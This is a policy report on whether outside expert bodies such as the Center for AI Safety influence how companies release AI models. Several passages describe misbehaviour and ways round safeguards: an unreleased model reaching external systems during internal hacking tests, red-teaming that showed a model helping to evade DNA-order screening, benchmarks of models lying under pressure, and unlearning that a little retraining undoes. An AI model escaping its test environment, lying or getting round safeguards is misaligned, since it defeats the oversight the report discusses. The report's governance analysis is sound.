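# Whether expert bodies such as the Center for AI Safety can shape how AI is released to the public

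## How an AI product reaches the public and which outside bodies take part

An expert body in AI is an organisation outside the AI developers whose work relies on specialist knowledge. Some expert bodies campaign, some test models before the public can use them, and others draft standards or summarise research for governments. Hardly any can stop a company from releasing a product, which means making it available outside the company. Any influence they have depends on the decisions of others, usually the company's own management and sometimes a legislature.

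The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes itself in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* as a San Francisco research and field-building nonprofit that also advocates safety standards. A separate arm, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies. CAIS brings individual experts together for public statements and research projects, but it is not a consortium because it has no member organisations.

Companies release models and applications. A model is the trained system. Disputes over release mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. An application is a product built on a model, such as a companion chatbot or a program that writes up a doctor's notes.

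### From trained model to product

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. At this point, nobody outside the company needs to know the model exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides what follows into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, staff use the model on the company's own projects before any customer sees it, and the company alone decides when this happens. Companies sometimes invite outside bodies to take part at this stage. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), describes in *Why donate?* a pilot assessment it ran of agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment examined the risk that such agents might act against their developers' intentions.

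Company staff also test the model for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company first runs fast automated tests for signs that a model may have entered a higher tier of risk. It then gathers evidence that takes longer to collect, such as attacks by human testers and consultations with specialists, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". The framework is concerned with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI does not release the model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds the level the company itself has decided is acceptable.

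A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers call for which safeguards or for a halt. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

Internal tests can disrupt a company's plans before any outside tester has seen the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.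 Two days later it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. A system card reports a developer's tests and safeguards for a model it releases, and this one includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such outside test. The biosecurity group gained access to the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio gained access.

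No outside body had a right to that invitation. OpenAI promises in its governance framework only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, an eWeek article based on a Financial Times story. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic on earlier models, so even an established tester can lose access from one release to the next.

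At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about release, which the company's leadership "can approve or reject" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees the result. A rating at the top threshold does not forbid release, and OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the system card passage in which OpenAI gives this rating and explains that it has applied its strongest safeguards yet.

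Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. Anthropic needs the approval of the board and trustees only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

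The policy also provides for outside reviewers, and the written terms are good. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the company's Risk Report, and may publish criticism. Since April 2026, the trustees can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). But a damning review would usually arrive after the release it concerned, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and they mostly cover models already in public use. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and their reviews do not bind the company. The policy requires a full review only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has also cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge the risk.

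Many developers open access in steps, a practice called staged release. Selected partners may get access first, and their version may have fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic's policy, for instance, provides for exempting trusted users from its classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The same model can also be released with different safeguards. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as one model "under the hood", with classifiers added to Fable, the publicly available version. An expert body that fails to persuade a developer on whether to release a model may therefore still influence who gets which version.

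Once a model is public, anyone who can pay for access can test it without asking permission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces that the models are available through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety introduced a public dashboard that ranks frontier models on capability and on six tests of risky behaviour. Other bodies examine the system cards that developers publish about their models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google, and judges how far a reader could verify them. This work comes too late to delay the launch, but it can still affect later changes and the next model.

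In the last stage, another company, such as a start-up or a hospital supplier, builds an application on the API and chooses when to launch it, within the model owner's terms of use. The company adds its own instructions, data and design, so a laboratory test of the underlying model reveals little about how, for example, a companion chatbot will treat a lonely teenager over several months. Outsiders have to examine the application separately, and its maker decides whether they can do so before launch.

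### Reversible and irreversible release

In all the cases described so far, users send requests to the model and receive answers. The model's weights stay on servers the company controls, so it can add a classifier, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model.

Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't then withdraw the model, because deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Center for AI Safety staff made the same point in a newsletter note on a paper about 16 unsolved safety problems in open models, "which attackers can freely modify".

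How a company releases a model determines when an expert body's findings can change it. If the company hosts the model, it can still make changes when someone finds a flaw a month after launch. If the weights are public, the finding can warn people and perhaps improve the next model, but the flawed one stays in circulation, so evaluation before release is the last chance to change what people receive.

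A company cannot fully reverse a release, even when the model runs on servers. Thieves may take the weights, so OpenAI encrypts them and requires several people to approve access. Competitors can also train their own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz lists stronger protection against it among the changes in GPT-6.2. Withdrawing a model also does not help people it has already harmed.

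### The outside bodies

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Future of Life Institute are campaigning and research nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Such groups can speak freely, and they usually work outside the companies that develop AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, only barely counts as an outside body because its members are the firms whose releases are in question. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and the six board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had about $3 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year. It writes guidance on testing and safeguards, and in March 2025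 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses and threats. More recently, it drafted a common framework on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026.

The Partnership on AI spreads control more widely. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, and directors do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. The Partnership lists MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmark tests, as a nonprofit partner.

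Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, without which it could hardly do its work. The UK and US governments have their own testers, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. Scientific panels assess evidence for governments. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys research and does not rule on particular releases. The European Union's AI Act gives a panel of independent experts slightly more influence by allowing it to send the regulator a formal alert about a model.

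| Body | Members | Funding | Formal power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | None | Donations | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier AI developers | Industry | None; issues guidance |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities | Foundations and corporate gifts | None; issues guidance |
| METR | None | Donations, a small EU contract, free model use | None; tests by agreement |
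| UK AISI and CAISI | None | Public money | No veto; test by agreement |
| EU scientific panel | Individual experts | Public money | Can alert the regulator |

The kinds of outside body depend on one another more than the table suggests. SecureBio developed its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, partly with developers' money. The grant came from a fund that four developers and several philanthropists set up and that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. SecureBio used the test on GPT-6.2 Astra, and CAIS uses part of it in its risk ranking.

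### When an expert body is effective

In the rest of this report, an expert body is "effective" if it shapes a release, meaning that its work changes whether the release happens, when it happens, who it is for or what safeguards it has. A body can be busy and respected without being effective in this sense.

Nobody can observe how a product would have been released without an expert body's work, so any judgment about the body's influence rests on circumstantial evidence. The work has to come before the change in the release, and the change should be a response to that work in particular. It also matters whether an accident, a rival's launch or a legal duty would have caused the change anyway.

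SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a fairly clear case of an outside body influencing a release. The group asked a version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported the lapse, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them, still with the classifiers off. The timing and content of the change are consistent with SecureBio having prompted it, though OpenAI's own staff might well have caught such a large drop before launch. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so an ordinary user would have noticed no difference. The repair matters if someone gets past the classifiers or has permission to work without them. SecureBio therefore probably did shape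 the release, but only modestly and only in its safeguards.

An outside body can be consulted on a model without having a formal role in decisions about its release. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needs, and with no "formal expectation it would inform deployment decisions". METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

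Being quoted by a company is also not enough to show influence. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and added that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". METR's agreement makes the judgment more credible but is not evidence that METR changed anything, although a contrary result might have. The criterion can miss some influence, because a company that expects a thorough outside test may fix a weakness beforehand, leaving no evidence of the tester's effect.

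Some changes to AI releases would have happened without expert bodies. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On this account, the company paused because of its own accident, in which an unreleased model reached external systems during internal hacking tests. The following month OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 after widespread security worries, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. We would need to know whose worries moved the company before crediting an expert body with this change in timing.

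Influence through safety frameworks is harder to measure. METR developed an early version of the idea that safeguards should increase with a model's measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that its approach draws on METR's proposal. So when OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have crossed a threshold, it was arguably applying an idea that came partly from outside. It is difficult to know whether OpenAI would have developed something similar by itself. Showing that an expert body influenced a release in this way requires evidence that it changed the company's rule, and separate evidence that the rule changed the release.

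## Four views of who should decide when AI is released

Companies make nearly all release decisions themselves, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether they should. Some believe that a consensus among experts can guide companies without legal force. Others want binding law, and still others would leave the decision to the developers. A smaller group would give it to private experts licensed by the government. Few people hold only one of these views. Dario Amodei, for example, runs Anthropic, which decides on its own releases, but he also campaigns for a law that would limit that freedom.

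### Agreement among experts

The best-known theory of how experts sway people with more power comes from the study of international relations. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of a political science journal, Haas (1992) argued that governments that don't understand a technical problem rely on groups of specialists to work out what they want. He called such a group an "epistemic community", a network of professionals whose expertise others recognise and whose knowledge policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. A thousand people who sign the same warning may not meet this demanding definition, because they may share the values and little else.

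In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders face a problem they can't assess, often after a crisis, and ask for advice. The experts' interpretation of the problem changes what the leaders see as their own interests. Some experts then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their view outlasts the crisis. Experts can also cause the crisis by publishing a finding that alarms the public. Haas and the other contributors to the special issue looked for this pattern in cases including nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer, partly by comparing countries with and without an active expert community.

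The argument applies fairly easily to AI releases. No one, including its developer, fully knows what a new frontier model will do. Even without a statute, experts who agree on the dangers can put them on the agenda and then write standards that describe what a careful company does. Outsiders can then see when a company falls short of those standards, and the company's reputation suffers.

The argument is weakest when it moves from governments to companies. A government negotiating over the ozone layer may not know where its interest lies, but a company with a finished model and a rival about to launch usually does. Haas was cautious even about governments, because leaders expect to stay in control when they consult experts, and politics tends to settle the matter when the experts disagree. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that later research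 had mostly looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such case studies make it hard to tell how often expert communities get their way, since researchers seldom write them about ignored advice.

Lawyers have a more practical version of the idea called soft law, which includes guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that set expectations but that no government directly enforces. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defends it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), partly because it is faster than legislation. He recalls that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only legislation could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote.

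Marchant also argues that people outside government can enforce a norm. The top academic journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they follow agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company's legal liability, and courts can hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring a well-established principle. Companies may also behave well to avoid formal regulation.

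Marchant's own evidence is less encouraging. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez assembled a database of 634 soft law programmes on AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Those programmes did not necessarily fail, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether they had. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will certainly abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks the number of such norms does harm through a "crying wolf" effect, in which urgent principles that nobody enforces gradually lose their authority.

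The most important difficulty, which Marchant concedes, is that guidelines work best when every company gains by following them, as with standards that make products compatible, whereas AI companies would have to follow some that cut their profits. A guideline to delay a model's release is one of these. This also weakens the stem cell comparison, because biologists need journals, whereas a company can sell access to a model without an editor's approval, though it may well need an insurer. Marchant calls soft law a "second-best approach to governance" in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which seems about right, even though it comes from a defender of soft law.

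Partnership on AI is an example of turning agreement into instructions. From April 2023 it consulted people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and research institutes. Partnership on AI (2023) published draft instructions for comment that October, about a week before the first global summit on AI safety.

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, gives developers a checklist of practices based on their answers to questions on a website. Developers choose one of three types of model, from narrow tools such as music generators to frontier models, and one of four kinds of release, then say whether the release is a major update to an existing model. The checklist separates baseline practices, the suggested minimum, from recommended ones.

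One such checklist, in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), covers frontier models that stay on servers under the developer's control. As a baseline, the developer tries the model in limited settings before considering full deployment. It gives outside researchers access, computing power and time to test the model, asks independent third parties to audit it, and changes its plans in response to what they find. It also sets up a process for deciding "when a model should not be released". The recommended extras include a written argument for why the model is safe enough to develop.

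These instructions are sensible, but a company could follow nearly all of them and still release whatever it liked, because the checklist contains no test result that should stop a release. Partnership on AI recommends giving outside testers "sufficient" time but doesn't suggest how long that is, so nobody could use the checklist to judge whether the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the launch were enough. Its most concrete advice, in the 2023 version, was that developers should open access to frontier models in stages until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, so the guidance recorded a practice at least as much as it created one.

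The vagueness probably helps explain the broad support. Executives at Meta and Microsoft praised the draft, as did Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who added that "we urgently need updated regulation" of harms from automated systems. Partnership on AI describes its guidance as a complement to regulation. A year after the launch, its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the work as a lesson for the European Union.

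### Binding law

People who want binding law doubt that reputation can outweigh the money a company makes by releasing early. That financial pressure was unusually clear in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own models were dangerous and needed independent testing before release, while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the companies could present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. A reputation for caution may well attract investors, but they also reward sales.

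Supporters of law add that a company can reverse any restraint it adopts voluntarily, and that outsiders can't inspect its reasons. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 that month, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Barez said that "such choices should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process", and asked for a way to establish how the company had decided. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli was defending OpenAI's choice, not proposing a law, but the comparison still helps the case for one because carmakers don't decide by themselves whether such a car can be sold.

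Another premise is that a company that waits alone loses the market to its rivals, so waiting is practical only if a rule covers all of them. Amodei's campaign fits this reasoning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei has asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier company, and has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. His proposals include a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself.

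Many supporters of regulation don't want Amodei to write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Donald Trump is foolish to see no need for rules, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for "clear regulation, led by governments and not by AI companies". These writers value law partly because governments make it. A release can put people at risk who never bought the product and have no contract with the company, but who can vote for the lawmakers who regulate it.

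The best objection is that legislators don't know what to write. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic call this the "technical deficit". They point out that a statute can require a developer to assess the risk to public health without establishing how to measure the risk or how much is acceptable. Governments then hope that standards organisations will fill in the detail, but those organisations mostly describe procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on managing AI, a business chooses its own objectives, such as fairness, and then documents how it pursues them. Binding law can therefore leave decisions to expert bodies, which can in turn leave them to the company.

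The problem may be smaller than Hadfield and Clark suggest, judging by one of their own examples. Chinese officials turned their 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. So a government can write a precise rule within about a year if it wants to. This does not show that a precise rule makes a model safer, and Hadfield and Clark say that nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of the systems.

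### The developer's own judgment

Republican leaders in Washington argued the opposite for much of September 2026. According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off policy, answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois made a similar point in the Associated Press story, saying that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

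One serious argument for letting developers decide is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. The developer has trained the model, used it internally and seen test results that it may never publish, while an outside tester has only a few weeks with it near the end. Companies also invented many of the methods that outsiders now use. Hadfield and Clark, who want to take some of this work away from developers, acknowledge that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, developed inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

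Defenders of this position also believe that companies have enough reason to be careful, because a bad release loses them customers. Google took this view in 2019, describing self-regulation and co-regulation as "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use". The events of 2026 offer it some support, since no statute obliged OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1.

Outside gatekeepers can also do harm. If a useful medical or programming tool waits three months for approval, people go without it during that time, and nobody counts them as victims of the delay. Requiring approval may also protect the companies that already lead, since a large developer can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in sales and a start-up can't. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes, and some critics extend this suspicion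 to safety experts in general.

Few people who hold this view oppose all rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Some also support soft law. The essay *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022) argues that heated debates about statutes distract from the informal governance that already works. The Trump administration itself evaluates some frontier models through CAISI, while insisting that the companies are responsible.

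The argument from knowledge is good, but it doesn't fully support its holders' conclusion. A developer knows how it built a model but much less about what millions of people will do with it. Hadfield and Clark observe that designers of general systems are selling tools that they "cannot possibly test and validate in all uses". A developer that knows about a flaw may also launch without fixing it. Entrenchment is a strong objection to costly rules for everyone but a much weaker one to rules that apply only to the largest developers, although even those can discourage a smaller firm from growing past the threshold.

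### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark try to use the technical skill of private experts while keeping public control. They accept that companies have the knowledge to regulate AI in detail and that legislators do not. But they object that relying on companies and industry standards bodies creates a "democratic deficit", because private people end up making choices that belong to the public. Engineers could write safety standards for steamboat boilers in the 1830s because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. People do not agree that widely on how to trade innovation against economic stability, or on what counts as discrimination by a hiring program. This is also a good argument against relying on expert agreement alone, since experts may agree on the measurements but have no special standing on the values.

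Hadfield and Clark also start from the premise that investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for controlling it. They think public agencies are bad at inventing such tools, even when they manage to hire good engineers, so they want a market in which people can profit by building these tools.

Under a proposal called "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private organisations, for-profit or nonprofit, apply for licences to regulate by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. The government then requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Each company chooses its regulator and may switch, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government audits the results and can suspend or revoke their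 licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, distinguishes this from self-regulation on the grounds that the government, rather than the regulated company, decides what regulation must achieve.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A licensing agency of experts would judge whether each applicant's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The experts would start with this general principle and add more exact measures over time. Nonprofits that now test by invitation, such as METR, could raise money to compete for the work or become businesses.

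Self-driving cars crash often enough for a government to compare accident rates between regulators, but AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare to compare this way, and nobody wants to wait for more of them. For the rarest and worst harms, the public mandate amounts to a panel of experts judging other experts, so the scheme still needs the kind of agreement that Haas described.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other risks. They write that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that point, since the board of the Frontier Model Forum represents just six firms. A regulator with six possible customers can't easily risk offending one of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies carried no liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. The US aviation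 regulator underfunded its oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, although government inspectors had repeatedly reported the weakness. Hadfield and Clark conclude from both cases that somebody has to pay to supervise the regulators. They admit that their model can't create political will where it is missing.

This proposal is stronger than the one from OpenAI representatives, who have argued that the labs need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. Under their plan, the government would not license the auditors, set the outcomes or require companies to buy their services, so a company could choose an auditor it liked or stop using one. Clark's employer has an interest in how any such scheme turns out, which is a reason to examine the details closely but hardly refutes the argument.

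### What makes a company wait

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats Hadfield and Clark's proposal as one possible setting for a wider family of methods that reduce risk by measuring and pricing it. The idea of a price offers a way to compare all four views. Suppose a company knows of a fault in a finished model. It can release now, or wait three months and repair the fault. Let p be the chance that the fault is exposed if the company releases now, L the loss it would then suffer, and B what it gains by releasing now instead of later. A company that cares only about money holds back when

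p × L > B

The American judge Learned Hand used a similar inequality in 1947 to define negligence. Hand's L was the injury to the victim, while here L is the company's own loss, so harm to strangers counts only if it causes the company lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose B is $40 million, L is $300 million and p is 10%. The expected loss is $30 million, which is less than B, so the company releases the faulty model. It would wait if p were above about 13%. Each row of the table changes only one of these figures.

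| View | Term its holders claim to move | Invented change | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | p, and the reputational part of L | Outsiders know what to look for, so p is 15% | $45 million | Wait |
| Binding law | L, by adding fines; B, by making rivals wait too | A $200 million fine brings L to $500 million | $50 million | Wait |
| The developer's own judgment | None; L is already high | Lost trust in all the company's products puts L at $600 million | $60 million | Wait |
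| Licensed private regulators | p, by inspection; L, through loss of approval | Compulsory testing raises p to 30% | $90 million | Wait |

The numbers are invented so that each view comes out ahead in its own row. The model is more useful for finding limits. The chance of exposure can't exceed 100%, so experts who can only expose faults can't deter a company whose gain (B) is larger than its possible loss (L). If an upcoming stock market listing raised B to $400 million, the company in the example would release even if exposure were certain. Deterring it would require raising L or lowering B. Legislators can do both, but experts can do so only through other people, such as insurers who refuse cover or customers who leave.

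The model also assumes that the company already knows about the fault, so it leaves out the most basic thing testers do, which is find faults. SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing certain dangerous requests. That report probably mattered because it alerted OpenAI to the problem, not because OpenAI feared exposure. Nobody knows p or L with much confidence for a new kind of system, either. The model fits the most extreme harms especially badly because a company can't lose more than everything it has. The maximum value of L is therefore roughly the same for a disaster that would kill a million people as for one that would only bankrupt the developer.

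The inequality also leaves out conscience. The Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and called publicly for a pause, and executives may refuse to release something for reasons they would never express in dollars. Companies also have options between releasing and delaying, such as a staged release or an added safeguard, and an expert body may find one of those much easier to win than a delay.

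### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about legitimacy. Someone who believes that only an elected government may accept a risk on the public's behalf won't be persuaded by proof that companies are careful. Most of the rest of the disagreement is about facts.

Anyone who relies on expert agreement needs to know whether the experts agree on which findings should stop a release, or only that some should. They also need evidence that companies follow advice that costs them money. Those who trust the developer's judgment need similar evidence that companies keep safety promises that nobody can enforce, even when a rival is about to launch.

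The size of p depends on how often outside testers find a serious fault in the few weeks and with the access that companies allow, and how often they find it early enough for the developer to repair it. If they seldom do, publishing standards will not frighten many companies, and a licensed regulator would need much better access than testers have now.

The main question about binding law is how governments would use their power over releases. They might act promptly on the dangerous models, or slowly on all models, which would burden mostly users and small firms. Regulatory markets raise the narrower question of whether a private regulator would refuse to approve a customer that can switch to a competitor. Evidence from other industries may help answer it.

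## What the Center for AI Safety has changed and what it has not

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Hendrycks, its executive director, was already well known for designing tests of AI models, including MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that developers used for years to compare their systems. CAIS also did less visible work, such as giving academic safety researchers free computing power. It has tried to influence AI companies mostly through signed statements, benchmarks and one large campaign for a law.

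### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published a 22-word statement whose signers wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it.

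Politicians reacted quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including outside security testing before release. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

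Of these events, only von der Leyen's speech clearly depended on the statement, because she quoted it. The others came after the statement, but governments had begun to act before it. In April, Britain had announced £100 million for the AI taskforce that later became UK AISI, and a dozen members of the European Parliament had asked for a global summit after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. On 4 May, the White House had called in the heads of four AI companies. CAIS probably did affect public debate by making it easier for a prime minister to talk about human extinction without sounding eccentric. Given the earlier steps, Sunak might have held the summit anyway, but it is hard to say.

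Any influence the statement has had on products is indirect. At the summit, several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and UK AISI has tested many since, including GPT-6 Astra. If the statement helped bring about the summit, it deserves a little credit for those tests.

There is no sign that the Center's statement on AI risk directly affected the companies whose leaders signed it. Anthropic released Claude 2 six weeks later, and Google released Gemini in December. Neither company broke a promise, because the signers had agreed only that the risk deserved attention. That is probably also why Altman and Amodei could sign.

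### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. It could affect a release if a developer, or someone with influence over one, decided that a model with a certain score should not be released. CAIS built the following four benchmarks with the data company Scale AI.

| Benchmark | First published | What it measures | Main use by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
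| WMDP | March 2024 | Knowledge that could help someone make weapons or hack | xAI has reported scores in a model card |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Very hard academic questions | Google, xAI and others report scores at launch |
| MASK | March 2025 | Whether a model lies under pressure | xAI set a maximum score for release |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Share of freelance projects an AI agent completes acceptably | Little role in safety decisions |

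WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They test knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the worst of it, so CAIS could publish them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark, also tried to remove such knowledge from a small open model. They trained it so that hazardous text produced noise in its internal activations, while harmless text produced nearly the same activations as before. The model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31% (guessing would score 25%), and its general ability hardly changed.

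Developers who publish a model's weights have good reason to want such a method, because they can't add safeguards later. But the removal was shallow. Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported later in 2024 that retraining the altered model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the knowledge.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported WMDP scores in its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025. Under the risk policy that xAI published the same month, a high score would not have blocked the release. The policy instead set a limit on how often a model may answer dangerous requests, at fewer than one in 20. This is a defensible choice. A strong general model will know a lot of biology, so a test of knowledge is a reason to add safeguards and says little about whether those safeguards work.

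MASK, a CAIS benchmark, comes closer to deciding whether a model is released. It takes a model's answers to neutral questions as evidence of its beliefs, then compares them with its answers in situations that give it a reason to lie. In its 2025 policy, xAI made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK a condition of deployment. Hendrycks was advising the company at the time.

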